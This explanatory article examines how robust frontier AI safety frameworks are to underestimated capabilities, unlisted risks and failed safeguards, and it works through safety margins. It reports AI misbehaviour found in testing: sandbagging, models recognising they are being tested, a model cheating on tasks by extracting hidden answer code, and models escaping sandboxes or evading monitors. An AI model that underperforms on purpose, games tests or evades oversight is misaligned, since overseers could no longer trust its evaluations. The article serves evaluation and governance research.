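# Robustness of frontier AI safety frameworks to misjudged capabilities and unforeseen risks

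## What safety frameworks are and what robustness means for them

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for keeping severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. Most frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a biological weapon attack, a large cyberattack, or a model that its developer can no longer control. Companies publish them under different names, including Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI), and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind).

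Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that there is no common standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own. The meaning of "severe" varies even within one company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for regulators a year later, covers risks including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

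### Origins and place in law

Anthropic released the first framework in September 2023. METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had helped write it and published a general outline of such policies a few days later (Titus, 2024, *Scaling AI Safely*, Federation of American Scientists). OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit, 13 more companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising their own frameworks by February 2025.

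Two jurisdictions, the European Union and California, now refer to frameworks in their laws, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers the use of models inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

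OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet both laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for handling the most serious risks.

### One model, from the list of risks to the decision

Most frameworks follow a similar sequence. Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Larch and works under rules like those in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025.

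OpenAI drew up its list of risks before Larch existed. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own capabilities. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, in the sense that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Risks that fall short can go on a separate list of research categories, which OpenAI commits to study further. That list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One drawback of requiring measurability is that a grave danger does not qualify for tracking if nobody has yet built a good test for it.

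Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and each threshold requires its own safeguards. In biology and chemistry, Larch reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, with the right laboratory equipment, complete the whole production of a dangerous agent without a human.

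Testers cannot directly observe whether Larch has crossed such a threshold, because that would mean giving it to would-be terrorists and seeing whether they built weapons. Instead, they run stand-in tests and decide beforehand which scores would suggest a crossing. If the line were 70% on a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures and Larch scored 76%, that score would not settle the matter under the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI treats some of these tests as able to help rule out a crossing, but not as proof of one. Staff therefore add evidence from red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw dangerous help out of the model), outside experts and more expensive third-party tests, then judge all of it together.

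If the judgement is High, the developer must have strong enough security to keep thieves from copying Larch's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It must also have safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company gets access. If the judgement is Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security good enough for that level.

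People make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders, recommends safeguards. Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI went through the later steps with a real model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that models were approaching or reaching its thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had run further tests. In *Path to Astra*, it placed a model at Critical, the framework's highest level, for the first time and accepted that Astra required stronger safeguards.

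Each step relies on the steps before it. If the developer leaves a danger off the list, nobody sets a threshold for it or tests for it. If a test underestimates the model's capabilities, the framework never requires the safeguards that the model needs. Robustness is how much protection remains in such cases.

### The rubric

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published a rubric in September 2024 for governments, academics and civil society groups to evaluate safety frameworks. It has three categories, seven criteria and 21 indicators.

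| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence: will the company follow it? | Feasibility | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
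| | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance: can third parties vouch for both? | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

A grader grades the framework on each criterion, from A (any further improvement would be marginal) to F (almost every part needs work). The grade depends on how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. Graders could be independent experts who answer a survey, or experts in a Delphi study, who compare their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades. Auditors with access to confidential company information could also grade the framework.

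Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They think a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would deserve no praise, but an average would make it look respectable. They also acknowledge that robustness is hard to measure objectively and that few people have the expertise to grade it. The paper grades only five hypothetical frameworks, so it doesn't show whether graders would agree about a real one. Stelling and colleagues later scored twelve real frameworks on their own, more detailed scheme, and the median score was 18%.

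### Robustness and its four indicators

The rubric defines robustness as the extent to which a framework accounts for changes in the risks and for failures of the measures that assess or reduce them. Robustness matters because the field is young. A developer's threat models (its accounts of how a model could lead to harm) may be incorrect, its tests may miss dangerous capabilities, and its safeguards may work less well than it expects. Some harmful events will also be unforeseen. The risk literature calls these "black swans" or "unknown unknowns".

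Safety margins are the most direct of the four indicators. A developer has a margin if it acts earlier or more strongly than it strictly needs to. Larch's developer could apply the High safeguards from a score of 50% instead of 70%, or give a High model the safeguards meant for a Critical one. Redundancy means using several complementary methods to assess risks and several to reduce them. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation call this defence in depth. It is also called the Swiss cheese model, because each slice in a stack has holes but few holes run through the whole stack.

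Stress testing means testing the framework itself. The company can imagine that the framework has failed and work back to the cause, or list worst cases and check whether the rules would have protected against each. It can also pay outsiders to attack the framework's assumptions. Revision means regularly reviewing the framework in light of new findings. Ideally, the company also states the conditions under which the framework is valid and the points at which it must update the text before development or deployment goes ahead.

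The measures behind these four indicators protect at different times. Margins and redundant safeguards are already in place when an error occurs. Stress tests and revisions help only if the developer finds the weakness and fixes it before the error does damage, so a developer could review its framework every quarter and still have very little protection when a test result is misleading. None of the four indicators specifically covers the response after a safeguard has failed in use, although the definition includes that case. The closest is the advice, under stress testing, to plan for failures in advance.

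### How robustness differs from credibility

Credibility and robustness both fall under effectiveness in the rubric and are easy to confuse. A framework is credible to the extent that it is likely to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. The indicators of credibility are whether there is a clear causal path from the rules to lower risk, whether evidence supports that path, and whether experts find it convincing.

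Suppose that Larch's developer has good support for the 70% line. It ran a controlled experiment in which novices working with models that score below 70% did no better in the laboratory than novices with a search engine. Specialists reviewed the experiment and agreed.

Now suppose Larch scores 55%, but that score is too low because the testers used a poor prompt and gave the model no tools. Within a month of release, a user with a better set-up gets it to score 80%. The experiment was sound and the threshold was in the right place. But the developer set no margin below 70%, used no second method of testing and fixed no date for a retest, so its rules require no further action. This framework would merit a high grade for credibility and a poor one for robustness. Conversely, a developer that put its strongest safeguards on every model but barely explained why would have wide margins and a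 weak argument.

The boundary between robustness and credibility is less clear than the example suggests. A framework that breaks down at the first mistake is unlikely to keep risks acceptable, so the same fault could also count against its credibility. The two criteria differ mostly in their indicators, and two careful graders might assign the same weakness to different criteria.

### What robustness costs

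Alaga and colleagues warn that some measures meant to increase robustness may have drawbacks that outweigh the reduction in risk. If the developer applies High safeguards to Larch at 55%, and that figure is accurate, the safeguards will block legitimate questions from biologists and the company will pay for security it does not need. Alaga and colleagues advise graders to consider this possibility but give no method for doing so. The lack of a method matters because the value of a margin depends on how often tests are wrong and by how much, and the case for having a margin is strongest where nobody knows those figures.

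Titus had published a list of nine criteria a few months earlier. None is called robustness, a term that appears only in the heading ("robust Preparedness Frameworks"), but three partly overlap with it: frameworks should acknowledge unknown future risks, developers should err on the side of caution in their safeguards, and each framework needs a mechanism for regular updates. None of the nine clearly corresponds to redundancy or stress testing.

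One of Titus's examples shows why caution has to start below a threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed for a model at the "critical" level of autonomy if safeguards brought the remaining risk back down to "high". But the framework defined "critical" partly by the model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems under the security then in force. Other safeguards are of little use on a model that can do this, so the Federation of American Scientists recommended that developers not train or even possess a model that comes close to that threshold.

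### Three kinds of error

The failures that robustness has to cover fall into three kinds, and Larch could suffer any of them.

A model's capability is understated when its test result is lower than what it can do, as with the 55% score. The testers may have done too little elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, or the model may have held back. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

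An unlisted risk is a danger outside the tracked categories. Larch might be harmless in biology and cybersecurity but still do great damage in a way the company didn't list. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI's choice of categories gives low priority to 21 of the 24 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a general catalogue of AI risks. This count overstates the gap because the catalogue includes many harms well short of a catastrophe, but it does show how much depends on what the developer chooses to track.

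A failed safeguard is a measure that does not work in use as the developer expected. Larch's developer might measure its capabilities correctly and list the right risks, but then find that users can talk the model out of its refusals or that the model can escape its test environment. Axios reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and other leading developers had got past safeguards and sandboxes (isolated test environments) during testing, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Misjudging capabilities can also make safeguard failures more dangerous, because a developer that underrates a model will guard it lightly, and fewer safeguards then have to fail before someone comes to harm.

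## Why capability tests can underestimate a model

A capability test measures a model together with its set-up, including the prompt, tools, memory and amount of computation, so another team with a different set-up may get a different score from the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model can do with better elicitation. Larch's gap was at least 25 percentage points, because its developer measured 55% and a user got 80%. The gap could be larger, because nobody knows the highest score a model could reach. A developer can only keep improving the set-up and see whether the score still rises.

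### Weak prompts and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published two scores on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model reached 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. (A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task.)

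The Standard harness gives every company's models the same bare interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows long. At the "low" reasoning effort setting, the difference was even bigger, with scores of 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% on the Provider Adapter harness. The better result cost about $19,000 and the worse one about $26,000, so spending more on a test does not guarantee better elicitation.

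OpenAI had already explained the cause in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness for a low score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra, on games outside the public set, support the same explanation.

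ARC Prize defends using both harnesses. The Standard one compares companies on equal terms, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. A safety framework needs the higher score, because someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to choose the weaker harness. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but if it did, and a framework required safeguards from 80%, whether Astra got them would have depended on the harness used.

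### Gains after the test

Even careful testers can only use the techniques they know about. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques applied to a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. It compares these techniques by converting each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect.

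The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a model's training computation would have to increase to improve its score as much as the technique does. For example, Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much computation as Toolformer's original training.

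Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20, usually for less than 1% of the cost of training. But they ran no experiments of their own and had low confidence in each individual estimate. A gain on one benchmark is also much narrower than the general improvement from more training. The clearest consequence for safety frameworks is that many organisations that cannot afford to train a frontier model can afford to improve one.

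METR (2024) measured the elicitation gap using GPT-4 and 195 tasks in programming, research and reasoning. With a simple harness, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had fine-tuned and released by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

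METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it well. If so, most of the gap would close before the test. However, METR had only limited access for fine-tuning, left several obvious techniques untried, and did not focus on dangerous tasks. The Astra result is another reason not to treat eight points as a typical gap, because a change of harness alone added 37 points even though Astra was a finished commercial model. The tasks were very different, so a developer cannot use either figure to predict the gap on its own tests.

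More computation during the test can also raise a score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. They compared scores at the usual budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, with scores at a far larger budget. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

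| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
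| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The cybersecurity results are more concerning. AISI tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. In METR's 2024 experiment, by contrast, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. Newer models generally made better use of high token limits, so a developer that never raises the limit in its tests may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

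### Growth between scheduled tests

Developers often keep training a model after testing it. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The newer version, which AISI tested after publishing its first evaluation, was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, as McFadyen and colleagues note. The first evaluation was therefore out of date within weeks or months. METR pointed out this problem in 2024, and also noted that someone could steal a model's weights and improve the model without the developer knowing.

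One response is to assess the next stage of development as well as the current model. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and operating beyond anyone's control. That judgement held up when METR later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found an improvement in line with the existing trend, with no change in architecture or training incentives that would alter the risk. The judgement would have been much less useful if OpenAI had changed how it built the model, or if progress had suddenly accelerated.

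### Sandbagging

A model may also score low because it is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind trial of whether testers could catch this. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, scoring at least ten points below their ability on certain tests, and three were honest but could have odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team spent 160 person-hours trying to work out which were which by reading transcripts, testing different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, compared with an average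 of two and a half from tossing a coin for each model.

Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, the model regained its full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was. This matters less for capability thresholds, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored badly before.

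However, training on other tests did not work, so the tester needs a correct demonstration of the very task on which the model is holding back. The blue team got its demonstrations from a stronger model, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Human experts would have to write the demonstrations, and few people may be able to do that for some dangerous tasks.

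Taylor and colleagues also warn against reading too much into their result. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, which is closer to what a dishonest developer might do than to a model deciding for itself to hold back. A model that decided for itself might be easier to catch, since it might write out its reasoning, or harder, if it adapted to the testers' methods. The researchers think basic monitoring would probably catch current models doing this. The study had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often testers would succeed.

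Another idea comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians use multiple-choice tests to identify patients who feign memory loss. Guessing on 100 questions with four options yields about 25 correct answers, so a score of 10 would suggest that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that the test failed on small language models told to underperform, because they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A score near chance is therefore no evidence that a model is honest. Larger models might behave differently.

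### Models that recognise a test

A model that holds back only during tests must be able to tell when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which was which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

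The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, because they asked the models directly. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The transcripts of real use also came from public sources and may differ from a company's own traffic.

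Recognising a test lowers a model's score only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model.

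Researchers in this field may also not all be measuring the same thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several measures across 32 to 36 open models, and only one pair correlates significantly. In one experiment, rewording the prompts made a model's answers about whether it was being tested less accurate than chance, yet a classifier reading its internal activity could still tell test prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. A developer who only asks a model whether it is being tested could therefore be falsely reassured.

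So far, test recognition has caused more trouble for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then had some success adjusting its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often can't use this countermeasure because they lack access to the model's internals.

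### Tests that are too short or too easy

A test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest tasks. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a better model could barely score higher. The same problem affects METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of how well models work on their own. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. It then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, this estimate depends on extrapolating beyond them.

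GPT-5.6 Sol created a further difficulty by cheating more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for the same model:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours)
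- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The usual rule may underestimate the model, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate it, because a model can find the answer to a long task without being able to do the work. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A set of longer tasks would help with the ceiling, but the testers would also have to stop the model from finding shortcuts.

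METR still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures and on the assumption that this model did not depart from the trend. METR's test could not have ruled out such a departure.

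### Errors in the other direction

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The best evidence comes from biology, where models do well on written questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test whether this skill helps people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and had no human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

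The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions can. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading.

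The models in the trial may still have helped. People with access to them succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with access and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without the models and 40% with them, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

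The trial also has an elicitation gap. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and everyone had only four hours of training in using such models. Better-trained users might have got more help from the models, which have also improved since. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is strong evidence that a benchmark score alone does not show whether a novice could carry out the work, but it provides only weak evidence about what a skilled team could do with a current model.

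Generous testing conditions can also inflate scores. In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. A hacker gets similar feedback when an attack works, but someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days to learn that a step failed. In the runs without feedback, they still gave credit if any of the model's answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

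### What better testing can bound

Weak prompts, poor tools and small token budgets are the causes of underestimation that developers can do most about. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, describes the general method, which is to use testers who are at least as dangerous as the people who might misuse the model and see how far they get. If those testers use the best available harness and raise the token budget until the score stops rising, their result is a reasonable upper limit on what users with similar skills and resources could achieve. If the score is still rising when testing ends, as in AISI's hacking exercises, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

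Training a model on correct demonstrations offers some protection against sandbagging, but researchers have tested this only on models they had made to underperform. No comparable method exists for a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour from monitoring. METR considers it impossible to check for this in ordinary tests before release, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Harder tasks can raise the ceiling of a test, but until somebody builds them, a developer cannot tell how far its model exceeds the ceiling.

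Testing a model today can't put an upper limit on what it could do with techniques that haven't been invented yet. Redwood Research notes that a developer probably can't find testers to stand in for the whole machine learning research community, which may keep improving a model for years if its weights are public. Tests also can't show how capable the model will be after the developer trains it further. In both cases, the developer has to forecast improvements, watch for them and test again, with a safety margin to cover the time between tests.

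## Safety margins below capability thresholds

A safety margin is the distance between the test result at which a developer plans to act and the capability level it thinks is dangerous. Larch's developer had no margin, because it planned to act at 70%, the score at which it believed danger began.

### Three forms of margin

The simplest margin is a low trigger, such as 50% for Larch. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 uses one. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and its early-warning tests have an "alert threshold", a score which suggests that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* quotes this provision. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the paper, a review of five developers' frameworks, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction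 from AI.

A developer can also apply stronger safeguards than the measured capability requires. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security controls for work on Astra and for all other work related to cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also required a new monitoring system for certain training and tests of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had rated only High. Unlike a low trigger, this margin still helps if the safeguards turn out weaker than the developer expected.

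The other option is a precautionary rule, which requires safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. An ordinary rule requires them only if the evidence shows that it has. Larch's testers could not have ruled out a crossing with their poor set-up, so a precautionary rule would have required the High safeguards even at 55%.

A developer can use such a rule without knowing how wrong its tests are, but it has to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger the rule. Collman and colleagues point out that "cannot rule out" could mean a definite level of confidence or any chance above zero, and that Google DeepMind does not specify which. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a more demanding condition, under which work on safeguards starts once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. A model with a 20% chance of being over the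 threshold would not meet that condition, although the developer could not rule out that possibility.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose another developer measures its models by METR's time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. It thinks a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours. Time horizons double every 4 months, and a better set-up would double the measured one. The developer tests every 6 months and needs 3 months to build the safeguards. These figures are illustrative.

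The case to plan for is a model that scores just below the trigger, because the developer will then do nothing until the next test. Three things separate that score from the danger level: what the test missed, growth until the next test, and growth while engineers build the safeguards. Each multiplies capability, so the developer divides the danger level by all three:

trigger = danger level ÷ (elicitation factor × growth until next test × growth while building)

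Growth over a period is 2 raised to the power of (months ÷ doubling time), so six months gives a factor of about 2.8 and three months gives about 1.7. Multiplying these together with an elicitation factor of 2 gives 9.5, so the trigger is 40 ÷ 9.5, or 4.2 hours.

A model that scores just under the 4.2-hour trigger can serve as a check. With a better set-up, it could already do tasks of about 8.4 hours. By the next test, six months later, this higher figure has grown to about 24 hours. The test shows about 12 hours, well above the trigger, so the developer starts building safeguards. They are ready three months later, just as the model reaches 40 hours.

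Changing one or two assumptions moves the trigger a long way.

| Change to the example | Total factor | Trigger (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Safeguards ready in advance | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Tests every month | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Tests every month and safeguards ready in advance | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| Capability doubles every 3 months | 16.0 | 2.5 |
| Elicitation factor of 5 | 23.8 | 1.7 |

Saving a month in building safeguards lets a developer raise the trigger by the same amount as saving a month between tests. A developer that builds its safeguards early can therefore set a higher trigger. Halting training when a model reaches the trigger has a similar effect, because the model stops gaining capabilities from training while engineers build the safeguards. But if the model is already on the market, users can keep finding better ways to elicit its abilities.

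The calculation may also put the trigger below the capability of existing models. In June 2026, METR used its usual method to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, although it did not consider the figure robust. A developer that adopted the example's rule that month with a similar model would have had to act immediately and, at the assumed rate of growth, would have been nearly six months late.

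Some of the inputs are hard to obtain. Growth may come in jumps, and the elicitation factor is the least certain input. The gaps in the previous section range from 8 to 37 percentage points on very different tasks, and a gap in points doesn't convert into a factor. Sandbagging adds to the uncertainty because it could hide any amount of ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra deliberately underperformed without detection in adversarial tests. OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors in most of these tests, so the results don't show that it tends to do this.

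For a model that sandbags, OpenAI's April 2025 framework suggests either overcoming the sandbagging or using "a conservative upper bound" based on results in which the model did not sandbag. Using such a bound is another way of setting a low trigger, but it would be difficult to do if nobody has noticed the sandbagging.

### Provisions in real frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closest to this calculation. It measured progress in effective compute, the amount of training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase and every three months, and to design the tests so that a model that passed could be scaled up to six times the effective compute before becoming dangerous. This sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold test interval so that training could safely continue during testing.

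After a fourfold increase, however, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 to cover weak elicitation and the time needed to build safeguards. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 improved performance on the benchmarks they affected by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. The tests held every three months were meant to catch such improvements, but one good technique discovered between tests could have used up most of the buffer.

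The March 2025 version kept the fourfold interval and lengthened the three months to six. Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for a written case that the threshold was "sufficiently far away" (quoted by Collman and colleagues). A written case can draw on more evidence than a fixed factor. But an outsider could have checked the sixfold buffer against later models, whereas whether a threshold is "sufficiently far away" depends on Anthropic's judgment.

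OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. By April 2025, the framework tied testing mainly to releases, covering any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards did not address. OpenAI could also choose a version to test during training if its forecasts suggested that a severe risk could arise before release.

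OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that signal that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework doesn't say how far below the capability threshold to set these scores. If a model stays under them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that no further action is needed, so the safety margin depends almost entirely on where staff set them.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is meant to cover capability growth until the next test. But in its February 2025 framework, the company promises to test "regularly" without giving a fixed interval, so readers cannot work out the size of the margin. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added that it applies safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of its normal development process. On 17 April 2026, it introduced another kind of threshold in some domains, called Tracked Capability Levels.

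The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to set safety margins. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has the developer set a margin for each major risk. The margin must allow for capability gains after testing, for testers failing to elicit the model's full capabilities, and for safeguards that fail or that users bypass. The calculation above includes the first two but not the third, because it assumes that the safeguards will work once they are ready. If they might not, the developer needs stronger safeguards as well as a lower trigger.

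The Code calls for "appropriate" margins but doesn't specify a size. METR's template includes some of the information needed to set one, such as a forecast of when the developer's models will reach the next tier, with dates at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The margin should be based on the 10th percentile date, because a developer that plans around the median date will be late half the time.

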